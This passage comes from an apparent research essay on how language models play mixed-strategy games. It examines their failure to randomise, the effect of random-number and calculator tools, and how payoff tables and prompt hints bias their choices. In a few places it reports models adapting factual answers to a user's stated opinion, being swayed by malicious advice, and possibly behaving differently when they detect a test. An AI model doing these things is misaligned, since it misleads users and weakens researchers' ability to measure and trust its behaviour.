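| **Row plays Top** | 100k, 100 | 100, 200 |
| **Row plays Bottom** | 100, 200 | 200, 100 |

Row wants to match (Top with Left, Bottom with Right) and Column wants to avoid a match. The number k, which was 2, 4 or 8, sets Row's prize for matching on Top.

Let q be the probability that Column plays Left. Row's expected values are

Top: 100kq + 100(1 − q)

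Bottom: 100q + 200(1 − q)

These are equal when q = 1/k. If Column played Left more often than that, Row would always play Top, and Column would then do better with Right. If Column played Left less often, Row would always play Bottom, and Column would then do better with Left. Neither case is an equilibrium, so Column must play Left with probability 1/k.

The same reasoning gives Row's mix. If Row plays Top with probability p, Column expects 100p + 200(1 − p) from Left and 200p + 100(1 − p) from Right, which are equal when p = 1/2. This doesn't depend on k, which affects only Row's prize. When k rises from 2 to 8, Row should keep playing Top half the time, while Column should cut Left from 50 to 12.5 per cent. But when Goeree and Holt made the prize for Top eight times the base amount, 96 per cent of the people in Row's position chose Top.

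### Knowing the mix without being able to play it

In an early experiment, a model could write a program to play at random but couldn't play at random itself. Silva (2024), in *Large Language Models Playing Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium Games*, asked the open model Mistral v0.3 for the equilibrium of matching pennies, and it correctly answered 50/50. But when it played 1,000 times, it chose heads 78 per cent of the time. Telling it to play the equilibrium raised that to 82 per cent. When told to make its choice in Python, it wrote a program that picked heads or tails with equal probability.

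Silva then raised the opponent's prize for matching on heads from 1 point to 7, so that the model's equilibrium strategy was to play heads one time in five. Mistral wrote the same 50/50 program. Silva concluded that the model could not find the right mix for an unfamiliar game. Code had helped it carry out a strategy but not choose one. The mistake gave the opponent a chance to earn more, but it did not lower the model's own average score. The model still received 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, so an even split guaranteed it an average of zero, as in equilibrium.

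Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, compared how well GPT-4o describes a mix with how well it plays one. When asked to answer A with probability 70 per cent and B with 30, the model answered A in all 200 attempts, though it gave 70 and 30 when asked to describe the distribution. Over five such tasks, it misplaced 52 per cent of the probability when choosing and 3 per cent when describing. Describing was easier because the model could copy the figures from the prompt, but the result rules out misreading the prompt as the cause.

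Having a model pick a random number in its written reasoning did not solve this, because the number wasn't random either. For example, a model could pick a number from 1 to 100 and answer A if it is 70 or less. But when asked for a random whole number in that range, GPT-4o gave 42 in 78 per cent of attempts, and a model that always picks 42 will always answer A. Jang and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In three model families, the assistant version followed stated probabilities less well than the version without that training.

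Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, found that eight models treated a small difference in probability as decisive. When asked to answer "1" 49 per cent of the time, they almost always answered "0". The same thing happened in a practical task, assigning a piece of genetic code that matched two genes equally well. Five models worked out that they should choose gene A 40 per cent of the time, but almost never chose it. Yang and Zhang mention that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 produced the right frequencies when told to use code, but they don't give the figures.

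A model can do better without any tool if it gathers randomness from many small choices. Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, told models to write a random string of characters and then calculate their answer from it, for example by adding up the characters' numerical codes and taking a remainder. Suppose there are two options and the model picks one if the sum is odd. If each character has a 70 per cent chance of an odd code, independently of the others, then the sum of n characters is odd with probability

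(1 − (−0.4)ⁿ) / 2

Using five characters instead of one lowers the figure from 70 per cent to 50.5 per cent. When the two options had unequal probabilities, this method reduced the distance between five models' answers and the stated probabilities by 85 to 98 per cent.

Choosing each action at the right frequency is not enough to play a mixed strategy. In the repeated matching pennies games of *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, larger models came close to 50/50 by alternating between the two actions. In some games one player won every round, although both had played each action half the time. Foster saw something similar when he showed models a record of their earlier choices and asked for an even mix. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences of ten choices contained exactly five of each action, compared with about 12 expected if the choices were random.

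### Optional tools, required tools and inserted results

A model that plays predictably may not know that it should randomise, or it may be unable to. Yang (2025), in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, ruled out the second explanation by making the random choice for the model. The game was a horse race in which each player had seven horses of different speeds. In every round, both players secretly entered a horse they hadn't used yet, and whoever entered the faster horse won a point. Against an opponent who picks at random, every order of horses does equally well on average, so random picks by both players are an equilibrium.

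Before each round, software picked one of the model's remaining horses at random, and the model could enter that horse or choose another. Yang then checked how often the model entered the suggested horse. With seven horses left, a model that ignored the suggestion would enter that horse about one time in seven, and Yang assumed that a model trying to randomise would enter it about two times in three.

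The two weaker models, Doubao 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 mini, remained predictable whatever the prompt. The three stronger ones, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, randomised more when the prompt told them that doing so was the equilibrium. Against weaker opponents, the stronger models stopped randomising and exploited the opponents' patterns. Ignoring the random pick was good play in those games, so an experimenter can't count every case of it as a failure to understand the game. Each pair of models played only ten tournaments per prompt, so these differences are approximate.

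Yang's design differs from Foster's and Silva's in how much it leaves to the model.

| Arrangement | Example | What the model still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Optional tool | Foster's random number generator | Whether to randomise, with what probabilities, and whether to act on the result |
| Required tool | Silva's instruction to choose in Python | What the program does, including the probabilities |
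| Result inserted by the experimenter | Yang's random horse | Whether to use the result |

Researchers can observe whether a model chooses to use a tool only if the tool is optional. Requiring the tool still shows what the model does when it has to use it. If researchers instead give the model the result, it doesn't have to calculate or request anything, but the result can look like a recommendation. In *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers* (2024), software works out the equilibrium of a simplified dialogue and tells the model which kind of message to write next, so the model may simply be following advice.

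### Six models with an optional random number generator

Foster tested three open models (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three commercial ones (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). The game prompt listed both players' earnings for all four outcomes and described the opponent only as "another participant". It did not state a goal or mention randomising. The models made each decision in a new conversation, and Foster varied the letters labelling the actions and the order of the actions to cancel out any bias towards particular letters or positions.

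A separate task had no opponent and no prizes. The model had to choose between two letters, picking one of them with a probability stated in the prompt. This probability ranged from 1 to 99 per cent over nine versions. Because the prompt supplied the strategy, the model only had to carry it out.

In some runs of both tasks, the prompt added that a random number tool was available "if you find it useful". The tool returned a number between 0 and 1. It did not suggest probabilities or an action, so the model had to decide how to use the number. To choose an action with probability 0.25, for instance, it could choose that action whenever the number was below 0.25.

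Without the tool, the models nearly always chose the letter that the prompt gave the higher probability. Their choices differed from the stated probabilities by an average of 16 to 19 percentage points. A player who always chose the likelier letter, and split evenly when the two were equally likely, would have an average error of 15.4 points, so this habit accounts for most of the models' error. Reasoning first did not help, and Qwen3.8's error was 18 points when it reasoned, compared with 9 when it answered immediately.

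With the tool, the average error fell to between 1 and 3 points for all six models, about what chance alone would produce in samples of this size. The models requested a number in nearly every decision and almost always used it correctly. Since the tool left their instructions unchanged, their earlier failure came from lacking a source of randomness, not from a preference for the more likely letter.

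The game gave a different result. The table shows how often each model used the tool, and the gap between its choices and the equilibrium probabilities, averaged over both roles and all three values of k.

| Model | Used the tool at k = 2 | Used it at k = 4 and 8 | Gap without tool (points) | Gap with tool (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 99% | 99% | 17.3 | 2.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 99% | 85% | 19.5 | 4.8 |
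| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 97% | 94% | 25.2 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 96% | 62% | 22.2 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 62% | 17.1 | 12.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98% | 7% | 18.5 | 19.1 |

Without the tool, all six models chose according to their own prize. At k = 8, they chose Top between 95 and 99.7 per cent of the time when they played as Row, about as often as people did. With the tool available, Haiku chose Top 55 per cent of the time, close to the equilibrium, while Gemma 4 still chose it 99 per cent of the time.

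A model can use the random number tool and still play the wrong mix, as Nemotron did. It requested a number in 94 per cent of its decisions at the higher prizes, yet as Column at k = 8 it played Left 31 per cent of the time, when the equilibrium is 12.5 per cent. It could follow stated probabilities almost perfectly in the other task, so its remaining error here was probably in choosing the probabilities.

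### What declining the tool shows

Gemma 4 used the tool in every decision of the task with stated probabilities and in 98 per cent of the games at k = 2, so it could request a random number and act on it. When it declined the tool at higher prizes, it had probably already settled on an action.

Gemma 4's written reasoning in the runs without the tool supports this. Foster read 16 of its replies from games at the higher prizes, and in all of them the model worked out the equilibrium correctly and then chose a single action. In one, it wrote that it would be flipping a coin in equilibrium, and went on, "But since I have to pick one". In half of its replies as Row, it judged that Column would play Left more often than 1/k, which makes Top the better action. In the other half, it pointed out that the worst result is the same for both actions and that Top has the larger best result.

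The first of those reasons is a forecast about the opponent, which may be right or wrong. The second could be a preference for a chance at a large prize, or a rule of thumb that ignores how unlikely that prize is. We can't tell from how often a model uses the tool which reason it acted on. An experimenter could find out by telling the model that Column plays Left 5 per cent of the time. At k = 8, Top would then earn 135 dollars on average and Bottom 195. A model that had chosen Top because of its forecast should switch to Bottom. One that still chose Top would either be attracted by the 800-dollar prize or have miscalculated.

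Foster also warns against comparing the decisions in which a model used the tool with those in which it did not. The model chose when to use it, so the two groups of decisions differed from the start. At k = 2, for example, Row's and Column's positions are evenly balanced, and the models have little reason to prefer either action. Without the tool, Gemma 4 as Row responded to this balance by choosing the first listed action in all 1,440 decisions. With the tool, it may have used random numbers there mainly to break ties.

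The sound comparison is between all decisions made with the tool available and all decisions made without it. But the prompts that offer the tool also contain a paragraph about randomness, which could itself suggest that the model should randomise.

### When a predictable choice is not an error

A strong objection to treating these choices as mistakes is that both actions have the same expected value when the opponent plays the equilibrium, because the equilibrium probabilities are chosen to make them equal. At k = 8, a Row player facing the equilibrium earns 187.50 dollars on average from Top, Bottom or any mixture of the two, so choosing Top in a game played once loses nothing. Players randomise to avoid being predicted, but this opponent has no earlier rounds to learn from.

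If the opponent doesn't play the equilibrium, one action is usually better, and a player with a good forecast should choose it every time. One possible forecast is how the models themselves played as Column. Without the tool, GPT-6 Luna played Left 23 per cent of the time at k = 8. Against that, Top earns Row about 262 dollars and Bottom 177, so Luna's usual choice of Top was the best response to its own play as Column. Gemini 3.8 Flash never played Left at k = 8, and against that Top earns 100 dollars and Bottom 200. Foster notes that Gemini's beliefs in the two roles contradicted each other. As Row, it expected Column to play Left often enough to make Top the better choice, but as Column it played Right because it expected Row to go for the large prize.

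The objection is weaker when many people use the same model, because an opponent can learn from the model's games with others. To estimate the risk, Foster used half of each model's replies to find the opponent's best action and the other half to measure what that action would earn. Without the tool, the opponent's estimated gain over its equilibrium payoff was between 16 and 56 per cent. With the tool available, it was 4 to 14 per cent against Qwen3.8, Gemini, Gemma 4 and Nemotron, and too small to distinguish from zero against Haiku and Luna.

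These figures overstate the harm to the model's user, because one player's gain in this game is not always the other's loss. Suppose Column plays Left half the time at k = 8. Row can then earn 450 dollars on average by always choosing Top, compared with 187.50 in equilibrium. Column still earns 150 dollars, its equilibrium payoff, whatever Row does. Silva's modified game has the same feature.

The equilibrium mix isn't Row's safest choice either. At k = 8, it guarantees Row an average of only 150 dollars, whereas playing Top one time in eight guarantees 187.50. A cautious Row player therefore has reason to play Bottom most of the time, the opposite of what the models did. A model's distance from the equilibrium measures how closely its play matches the theory's prediction, not how much money it loses.

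Concern for the other player can also lead a player away from the equilibrium. When Row plays Top at k = 8, Column gives up 100 dollars by choosing Left over Right, and Row gains 700. A Column player who is sure Row will play Top, and who values each dollar Row gets at more than a seventh of a dollar of its own, should always choose Left. Foster read ten replies in which Haiku chose Left as Column and five in which Gemma 4 did. In all fifteen, the model thought its two actions were tied and broke the tie by choosing the one with higher joint earnings.

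Haiku chose Left in 17 per cent of these games at k = 8 without the tool and in 11 per cent with it. Its play moved slightly closer to the equilibrium, but the tool may have replaced a mild concern for the other player with a random draw. A tool that corrects errors in execution can hide a weak preference in this way, because a player who uses it to break a tie needs no other reason to choose.

### Calculators and solvers for the payoffs

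A random number tool does not help a model work out its payoffs. Few experiments appear to give a model a calculator or a code interpreter for that purpose, and there is little evidence on whether such help changes a model's choices in a game. Silva's model could have used Python both to solve the modified game and to make the draw, but it wrote code only for the draw.

The closest example comes from poker. Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, first examined how models played without help. The models got some figures wrong and failed to act on others that were right. GPT-4o treated a king and a ten as a weak hand and leaned towards folding, although a calculator gave the hand about a 60 per cent chance of winning. Qwen2.5 3B reasoned correctly that it should fold a weak hand, but then raised.

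A calculator could correct GPT-4o's mistake but not Qwen's. Suppose a player has to pay 2 chips to compete for a pot of 6, with no more betting to come. With a 60 per cent chance of winning, paying has an expected value of 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 2 = 2.8 chips, compared with zero for folding. A model that thought its hand was weak would have a reason to change its mind after seeing the 60 per cent figure, but a model that already knew it should pay and folded anyway would learn nothing new.

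Dai and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5 7B to call poker software. They tested it against four established poker programs in Limit Texas Hold'em, a two-player game with fixed bet sizes. Its average result over 100 games went from a loss of 121.6 chips before training to a gain of 45.0 after. A version they trained on expert play without the software lost 77.6.

This is a large improvement, but it reveals little about the model's preferences, because the software returned a recommended action along with the odds and the training rewarded the model for choosing that action. A model without this training, given a tool that returned only the chance of winning, would have to make the decision itself.

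Code can also serve as the strategy itself. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), each model writes a Python program to play a game such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and each program can read its opponent's code before it acts. The program then follows the rule the model wrote, so the model can't depart from its plan during a game. But the model may still have miscalculated the payoffs when it wrote the rule.

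The four-player public goods game from the worked example would suit a direct test with three versions. The model would have no tool in the first version and an optional calculator in the second. In the third, it would have to calculate everyone's earnings for several contribution levels before choosing. The third version is needed because a model that never uses an optional calculator may keep making the same mistake, and its unchanged choice would then look like a preference.

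The calculations a model requests would help show whether its choice was an error or a preference. If it calculated only its own earnings and contributed nothing, it might care about the other players but have overlooked their earnings, as may have happened in the games of Abels and colleagues. If it calculated everyone's earnings correctly and still contributed nothing, such an oversight would be much less likely.

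## How the help itself can push the choice

A payoff table gives a model information, but it can also suggest what the experimenter wants the model to do. A demand effect is a change in choice caused by that suggestion rather than by the information. When a model stops cooperating after it sees a table, the experimenter has to find out whether the model corrected a mistake or followed a hint.

Psychologists first studied this problem in people. *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962) describes informal trials meant to find a task that people would refuse. Each person received about 2,000 sheets of random digits and had to add every neighbouring pair, 224 sums per sheet. The experimenter gave up after five and a half hours. People usually kept going for hours even when a card told them to tear up each sheet they finished. They explained later that they had taken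 the task for a test of endurance or something similar.

Orne concluded that participants try to work out the purpose of an experiment and help it succeed. He called the cues that convey the hypothesis "demand characteristics". The procedure can be such a cue, because people who take a test twice with a treatment in between can tell that the experimenter expects a change. A model that plays a game, receives a payoff table and plays again in the same conversation gets the same cue, so each version of the prompt needs a new conversation.

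### How strongly people respond to hints

Zizzo (2009), in *Experimenter demand effects in economic experiments*, distinguishes social demand effects, where a person may feel pressure to please the experimenter, from purely cognitive ones, where the person just uses the available cues to work out what the task is about. Zizzo adds that demand effects usually threaten a result only when they push in the direction the experimenter predicts. If the experimenter expects help to lower cooperation, a hint towards selfishness could produce that fall on its own, but a hint towards generosity couldn't explain it.

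Random assignment doesn't solve the problem, because the treatment itself hints at what the experimenter wants. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) gives the example of a person who, without any hint, would always give away 4 of 10 dollars. In one version of the game the recipient knows about the choice, so the person infers that the experimenter wants generosity and gives 5 dollars. In another version the recipient doesn't know, and the person infers the opposite and gives nothing. The experimenter measures a difference of 5 dollars when the true difference is zero. Running a model hundreds of times with and without help has the same weakness.

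De Quidt and colleagues deliberately gave people hints to measure how much hints change their choices. In 11 standard tasks with about 19,000 participants, some people read that the researchers expected them to give, invest or work more than they normally would, and others read that the researchers expected less. If these hints are stronger than any hidden one, the choice people would make without a hint lies between the two results. Stating an expectation moved choices by an average of only 0.13 standard deviations. The average was 0.6 when the instructions said that a higher or lower choice would "do us a favor".

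The instructions for a 1985 bargaining experiment asked people, as a favour, to "simply set out to maximize your winnings". Economists later criticised those instructions for telling participants what to want. Many prompts for language models include a similar instruction. *CoopEval*, for example, tells the model to maximise its own points.

Later research on people is mostly reassuring. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, conclude that demand effects are limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with them. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* found no evidence of them in 2,254 participants who received explicit cues.

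### How strongly models respond

Models seem to follow suggestions more readily than people do. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, had eight models play a game in which each basket holds several kinds of prize, and the number of each kind is hidden. The player can pay to reveal these numbers before choosing a basket. Some rounds opened with a suggestion such as "Consider basket 6 - it has 8 A prizes!" The number was true, but the experimenters had picked the basket at random.

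People took the suggested basket 37 per cent of the time, while the models took it between 62 and 99 per cent of the time. All eight models earned less than people in these rounds. Following the suggestion can be sensible, since it reveals a high number for free, but GPT-4o probably gave it too much weight, because it earned about as much as people when there was no suggestion and less when there was one. Asking the models to reason step by step did not remove the effect.

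This is close to what happens when an experimenter states one correct figure from a game and leaves out the rest. However, the models date from 2025 or earlier, and they didn't accept every suggestion. When a suggestion came after the player had chosen a basket, people switched 34 per cent of the time, Gemini 1.5 Flash 13 per cent and o3-mini 15 per cent.

In a more recent study outside games, *Confirming Our Biases?*, Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026) told six models a user's opinion and then asked a yes-or-no question about it. The models, which included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, tended to adapt their answers to the prompt's framing, even on matters of fact such as whether the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees. A model may also adapt its move in a game to a belief it reads into the payoff table, though the study didn't test that.

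None of these studies measured whether a model plays a game differently when it has guessed the hypothesis or noticed signs of a test. An experimenter can ask the model about both after it chooses, as Orne recommended for people. He warned that the answers are hard to trust, because participants know they aren't supposed to have guessed and experimenters would rather not hear that they did. With a model, the question may also prompt a guess that it had not made when it chose.

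### When help changes what the model thinks the situation is

A demand effect can occur without any wish to please. In *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) studied models that play a person, such as a 30-year-old man who talks to a health coach. The model may fill in missing details about the man based on how the coach talks, playing a serious athlete if the coach uses technical language about exercise, or someone less active if the coach speaks generally. The two conversations then differ in the person as well as the coach, although both began with the same description.

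Something similar can happen when a model plays a game for itself. The prompt rarely says whether the decision is part of a game theory lesson, a psychology experiment or a real negotiation, so the model has to infer the setting. Its overall rate of cooperation is then

P(cooperate | prompt) = Σ P(cooperate | setting, prompt) × P(setting | prompt)

where the sum runs over the possible settings. Here is an invented example. A model cooperates 10 per cent of the time in what it takes for a game theory lesson and 80 per cent of the time in what it takes for a dilemma between people. Without a payoff table, it infers a lesson in 20 per cent of runs, so it cooperates 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 80 = 66 per cent of the time. With a table, it infers a lesson in 70 per cent of runs, and cooperation falls to 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 80 = 31 per cent. The table has more than halved cooperation without correcting any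 figure.

Lin and colleagues look for such shifts with negative control outcomes, which are answers that the treatment should not affect. In their studies these are stable facts about the simulated person, such as race. In a game, the experimenter could ask what setting the decision takes place in, or whether the other player is a person. The measure of the shift is the total variation distance,

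TVD = ½ Σ |P(answer with help) − P(answer without help)|

which is 0 if the help leaves the answers unchanged and 1 if the two sets of answers don't overlap. In the invented example it is ½ × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5, a large shift. Some distance will appear by chance in any small sample, and a distance near zero is reassuring only if the question concerns something that affects the choice.

If the distance is large, the experimenter can state the setting in every version of the prompt. Lin and colleagues found that specifying relevant details like this can substantially reduce the bias, while less relevant details had mixed effects and sometimes increased it.

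### Own payoffs and group totals

Choosing which payoffs to print is probably the easiest way to push a model by accident. In the public goods game from the worked example, each contributed dollar pays 0.50 to each of the four players. Suppose each player can contribute either all 20 dollars or nothing. Here are three correct ways to present the outcomes when the other three players contribute.

| What the help shows | If the model keeps its money | If the model contributes |
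|---|---|---|
| Own payoff only | 50 | 40 |
| Group total only | 140 | 160 |
| Every player's payoff | Model 50, others 30 each | All four 40 |

A model may assume that the figure it is shown is the one to maximize, so showing only its own payoff could favor keeping the money, and showing only the group's total could favor contributing. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023) found a related problem in simulations of people, where models gave background details added to the prompt more weight than real people would.

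The best single version is still a table of every player's payoff, without totals. Even this table can influence the choice. In the table above, four equal payoffs of 40 stand out as a fair result. Listing the model's payoff first may also make it seem more important, so the order of the players should vary between runs.

The experimenter should also run the own-payoff and group-total versions separately. The difference between them shows how much the model's choice depends on which figures it gets, but not which version is closer to what the model would do without a push.

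The experimenter can also tell the model that any aim is acceptable, including its own money, the others' money, fairness or anything else. The model is then less likely to read a column of figures as an instruction. However, mentioning fairness may lead a model to consider it when it otherwise would not have. The experimenter can therefore include the same sentence in every version, including the one without help, and vary the order of the aims. The sentence then can't explain a difference between versions, unless its effect changes when the model also has a table.

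### A named best response

Telling a model its best response is close to giving it advice, as were the safety statements in the auction experiments. Advice can influence a model even when the model can tell that the advice is bad. *Under the Influence* (2026) gave models advice from helpful and malicious advisers and found that either kind could sway them. When asked to rate the advised actions from −1 (completely against the goal) to 1 (ideal), the models gave harmful advice an average of −0.47 and helpful advice 0.54.

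If this also happens in games, a model could abandon a choice it prefers because the prompt names another, even though it knows the payoff of each. The simplest remedy is to give the payoffs without naming an action. To measure the effect of the advice, the experimenter can keep the correct payoffs but name the wrong action as the best response. A selfish model that relied on the payoffs would keep its money, while one that followed the advice would contribute. An altruistic model would contribute in either case, so this test would reveal little about a model that already contributed without help.

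The experimenter can also deliberately give the model wrong payoffs. In the example above, the experimenter could swap the model's own figures, so that the model appears to earn 50 dollars by contributing and 40 by keeping its money. If contributions rise, the model relies on the help and doesn't check it against the rules. If they stay the same, the model may have calculated the payoffs itself, ignored the help, or already been contributing for another reason.

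If the payoff table were true, a selfish model and a generous one would both have reason to contribute, so wrong payoffs test whether the model relies on the help, not what its aims are. Wrong payoffs also contradict the rules, which can make the prompt look like a trick, and a model that notices the contradiction may become more cautious in general. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) lists avoiding deception among the key principles for economic experiments on people. An experimenter who uses false figures should keep those runs separate from the main comparison.

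### A calculator and the idea of a right answer

Offering a calculator may suggest that the game is a mathematics exercise with one correct answer, which in textbooks is usually the choice that earns the player the most. Making the calculator optional weakens this suggestion, but the prompt still has to mention it. A model that declines the calculator may also have already chosen an action, as Gemma 4 probably had with the random number tool.

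A placebo tool, such as one that counts words or converts units, can help show whether mentioning a tool changes the choice. If it lowers cooperation about as much as the calculator does, the mention of a tool is enough to explain the change. If it has no effect, the calculator may have lowered cooperation by helping with the payoffs, by suggesting mathematics as a word counter doesn't, or both.

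A better check is to offer the calculator in a dictator game, which leaves almost nothing to calculate. If giving falls there too, the calculator must be doing something other than correcting arithmetic. A fall in the public goods game alone would be better evidence of a corrected error. The comparison isn't perfect, because the calculator could act as a different cue in each game.

*UNEXPECTEDPARROTS* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to find such misunderstandings. Its system has 50 simulated participants answer a draft questionnaire, then searches their written reasoning for different readings of the same question. An experimenter could test payoff tables and tools the same way, and rewrite any help that models describe as a goal, a hint or an exercise. A model's written reasoning may not determine its choice, so the search can reveal misleading wording but can't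 show that the final wording is harmless.

### Length, order and labels

Help makes the prompt longer, and the extra text can change the choice regardless of its content. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, measured effects of this kind in 13 small models that took personality questionnaires. They wrote five versions of the persona, the instruction, the question and the answer symbols, all with the same meaning, and measured how far each change moved the distribution of answers. On a rating scale, their measure is the average number of steps answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

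In most of the models, rewording the instruction or changing the answer symbols changed the answers more than rewording the persona or the question did. For a substantial share of the questions, these changes explained more of the variation than switching between five personalities. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, so leading systems may be less sensitive to them. Even so, an experimenter who has tried only one wording of a payoff table can't separate the effect of the payoffs from that of the wording.

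Placebo help controls for the length of the real help. In the public goods game, it could be a table of the same size that lists each player's seat number and arrival time. This also controls for the table format, but not for the mention of money. A strange table may distract the model or lead it to look for a hidden meaning, so one placebo isn't enough.

Order and labels need separate controls. Shuffling only the order of the actions would not have removed the bias towards the letter A that Sobotka and colleagues found in Llama. Shuffling can also hide a bias, because a model that always picks the first action will cooperate in half of the shuffled runs, which looks like a mild and steady preference. The experimenter should therefore report the results for each order and each set of labels as well as the average.

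### A full set of prompts

The main comparison in the public goods game needs five versions, and a sixth can test reliance on the help.

| Version | What it adds to the rules |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing |
| Placebo | A table of seat numbers and arrival times |
| Full neutral table | Every player's payoff for each action and each number of other contributors, without totals |
| Own payoffs only | The model's payoff in the same cases |
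| Group totals only | The four players' combined payoff in the same cases |
| Wrong values | The full table with the model's own payoffs swapped between the two actions |

All versions should describe the same setting and say that any aim is acceptable. Each should be written in several wordings, with the order and labels of the actions assigned at random. After the model chooses, the experimenter asks it what it would earn from each action, what it was trying to achieve and what it thinks the experiment is about. These questions come last because asking them before the choice could also act as help.

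With 200 runs per version, a cooperation rate near 60 per cent has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. That many runs can detect a fall to 20 per cent but not a fall to 58. If all 200 runs use the same wording, the margin covers only the randomness of the model's answers, not the effect of the wording.

### Two invented results

The percentages below are invented. They show how often two models might contribute in the five main versions.

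| Version | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60% | 60% |
| Placebo | 58% | 58% |
| Full neutral table | 22% | 55% |
| Own payoffs only | 20% | 20% |
| Group totals only | 25% | 80% |

An experimenter who ran only the baseline and the own-payoff version would see contributions fall from 60 to 20 per cent in both models, and would probably conclude that both had been contributing by mistake. The difference between the models shows up only in the other versions.

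The first model's contributions fall to between 20 and 25 per cent whichever correct figures the prompt contains, even when those figures show only that contributing raises the total. Any effect of showing the totals would be to encourage contributing, so a hint about the goal is a poor explanation for the fall. The placebo rules out added text as the cause of most of it. The most likely explanation is that the model had the payoffs wrong.

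The second model contributes about as often with the full table as with the placebo, so showing it all the payoffs makes little difference. Its choice changes only when the prompt singles out one kind of payoff, and then it shifts towards the option that payoff favours. The fall to 20 per cent is therefore probably an effect of the prompt's emphasis, and is no reason to call the original contributions a mistake.

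The two one-sided versions also give a range for the answer. If showing only the model's own payoffs pushes it towards keeping its money, and showing only totals pushes it towards contributing, then a model with correct figures and no push should contribute at a rate somewhere between the two results. For the first model that range is 20 to 25 per cent, well below the 58 per cent with the placebo, so correct information would lower its contributions wherever in the range the true rate lies. For the second model the range is 20 to 80 per cent, which includes the placebo result, so the range alone can't show whether correct information would raise or lower contributions. The full table is the better guide there, but it gives only one result within a wide range.

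The bracket depends on each one-sided version correcting the error, and group totals may fail to do so. A model that mistakes the group's return for its own could read the totals of 140 and 160, count the whole extra 20 dollars as its own, and keep contributing. A result of 22, 20 and 60 per cent could then mean either that the totals left the mistake in place or that they suggested cooperation to a model that no longer made it. The question about what the model would earn could help to distinguish these explanations.

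Unlike the placebo, all three tables may also suggest the selfish choice, because any payoff table can evoke lessons in which that choice is correct. This may have happened in the climate game, and it could produce the first model's results even if that model made no error. To check, the experimenter can add the bonus of 0.60 per contributed dollar from the worked example. If everyone else contributes, the model then earns 52 dollars by contributing and 50 by keeping its money. A table that corrects errors should not lower contributions in this version. If the table does lower them, the model is probably reacting to the presence of a payoff table and not to the numbers in it.

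### When no prompt is neutral

The prompt without help, which all of these comparisons use as a starting point, also contains suggestions. Orne thought it futile to imagine an experiment without demand characteristics, because people look for a purpose even where there is none. The evidence that small details matter is stronger for models. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, changing the units of the payoffs moved cooperation by up to 64 percentage points, even though the change had no consequences for anyone. Wang and colleagues found that offering a fixed list of answers instead of an open question significantly changed what four models did in about half of their games.

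So the 60 per cent in the baseline is not the model's true rate of cooperation, and a change from it is not necessarily a departure from the model's preference. The test can still show the effect of the added information if the other suggestions have the same effect with and without it. The experimenter can't assume they do, but can use the method of de Quidt and colleagues to put upper and lower bounds on the rate of cooperation in both the baseline and the version with help.

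In another invented example, the first model has no table and contributes 70 per cent of the time when it is told that the researchers expect players to contribute more than usual, and 50 per cent when it is told that they expect less. With the full table, the rates are 30 and 15 per cent. The smallest fall consistent with these figures is 20 points, from 50 to 30, and the largest is 55 points, from 70 to 15. Even the smallest is a clear fall, so hidden suggestions in either prompt can't account for the whole change.

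This reasoning works only if the deliberate hints are stronger than the hidden ones and the model follows them. It has an advantage over the own-payoff and group-total versions because the payoffs stay the same in both halves of each comparison. But models can respond too strongly. If a single sentence moves a model from never contributing to always contributing, the bracket covers every possible result and is useless. De Quidt and colleagues recommend the weakest hint that is still stronger than the hidden one, and with models it may take several attempts to find it.

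The prompt can also state that the experimenter decides at random whether to include the table. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* found that describing the experimental design made simulations of people more accurate, because the model no longer had to guess why the prompt contained certain information. But this also makes the purpose of the experiment easier to guess. Orne suspected that cues work best when they aren't obvious, and that people who recognise the hypothesis may overcorrect to seem honest. It is unclear whether models do this, so the experimenter should run the test with and without the statement.

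Differences between models can persist despite suggestions in the prompt. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues rewrote their public goods game as a community project in which members made investments. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 94 per cent of its tokens in both versions. The share of free riders among the o1-mini players fell from 69 to 46 per cent with the new wording, but o1-mini still contributed much less than Llama. A finding about which model gives more can therefore hold across wordings even when the exact rates are unreliable.

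Some users of these experiments don't need a neutral prompt. De Quidt and colleagues point out that an employee's response to what an employer seems to want can be part of what a researcher hopes to measure. Similarly, someone who wants to know how a shopping assistant will bargain should keep the hints in real customers' requests and add the payoff table to those requests.
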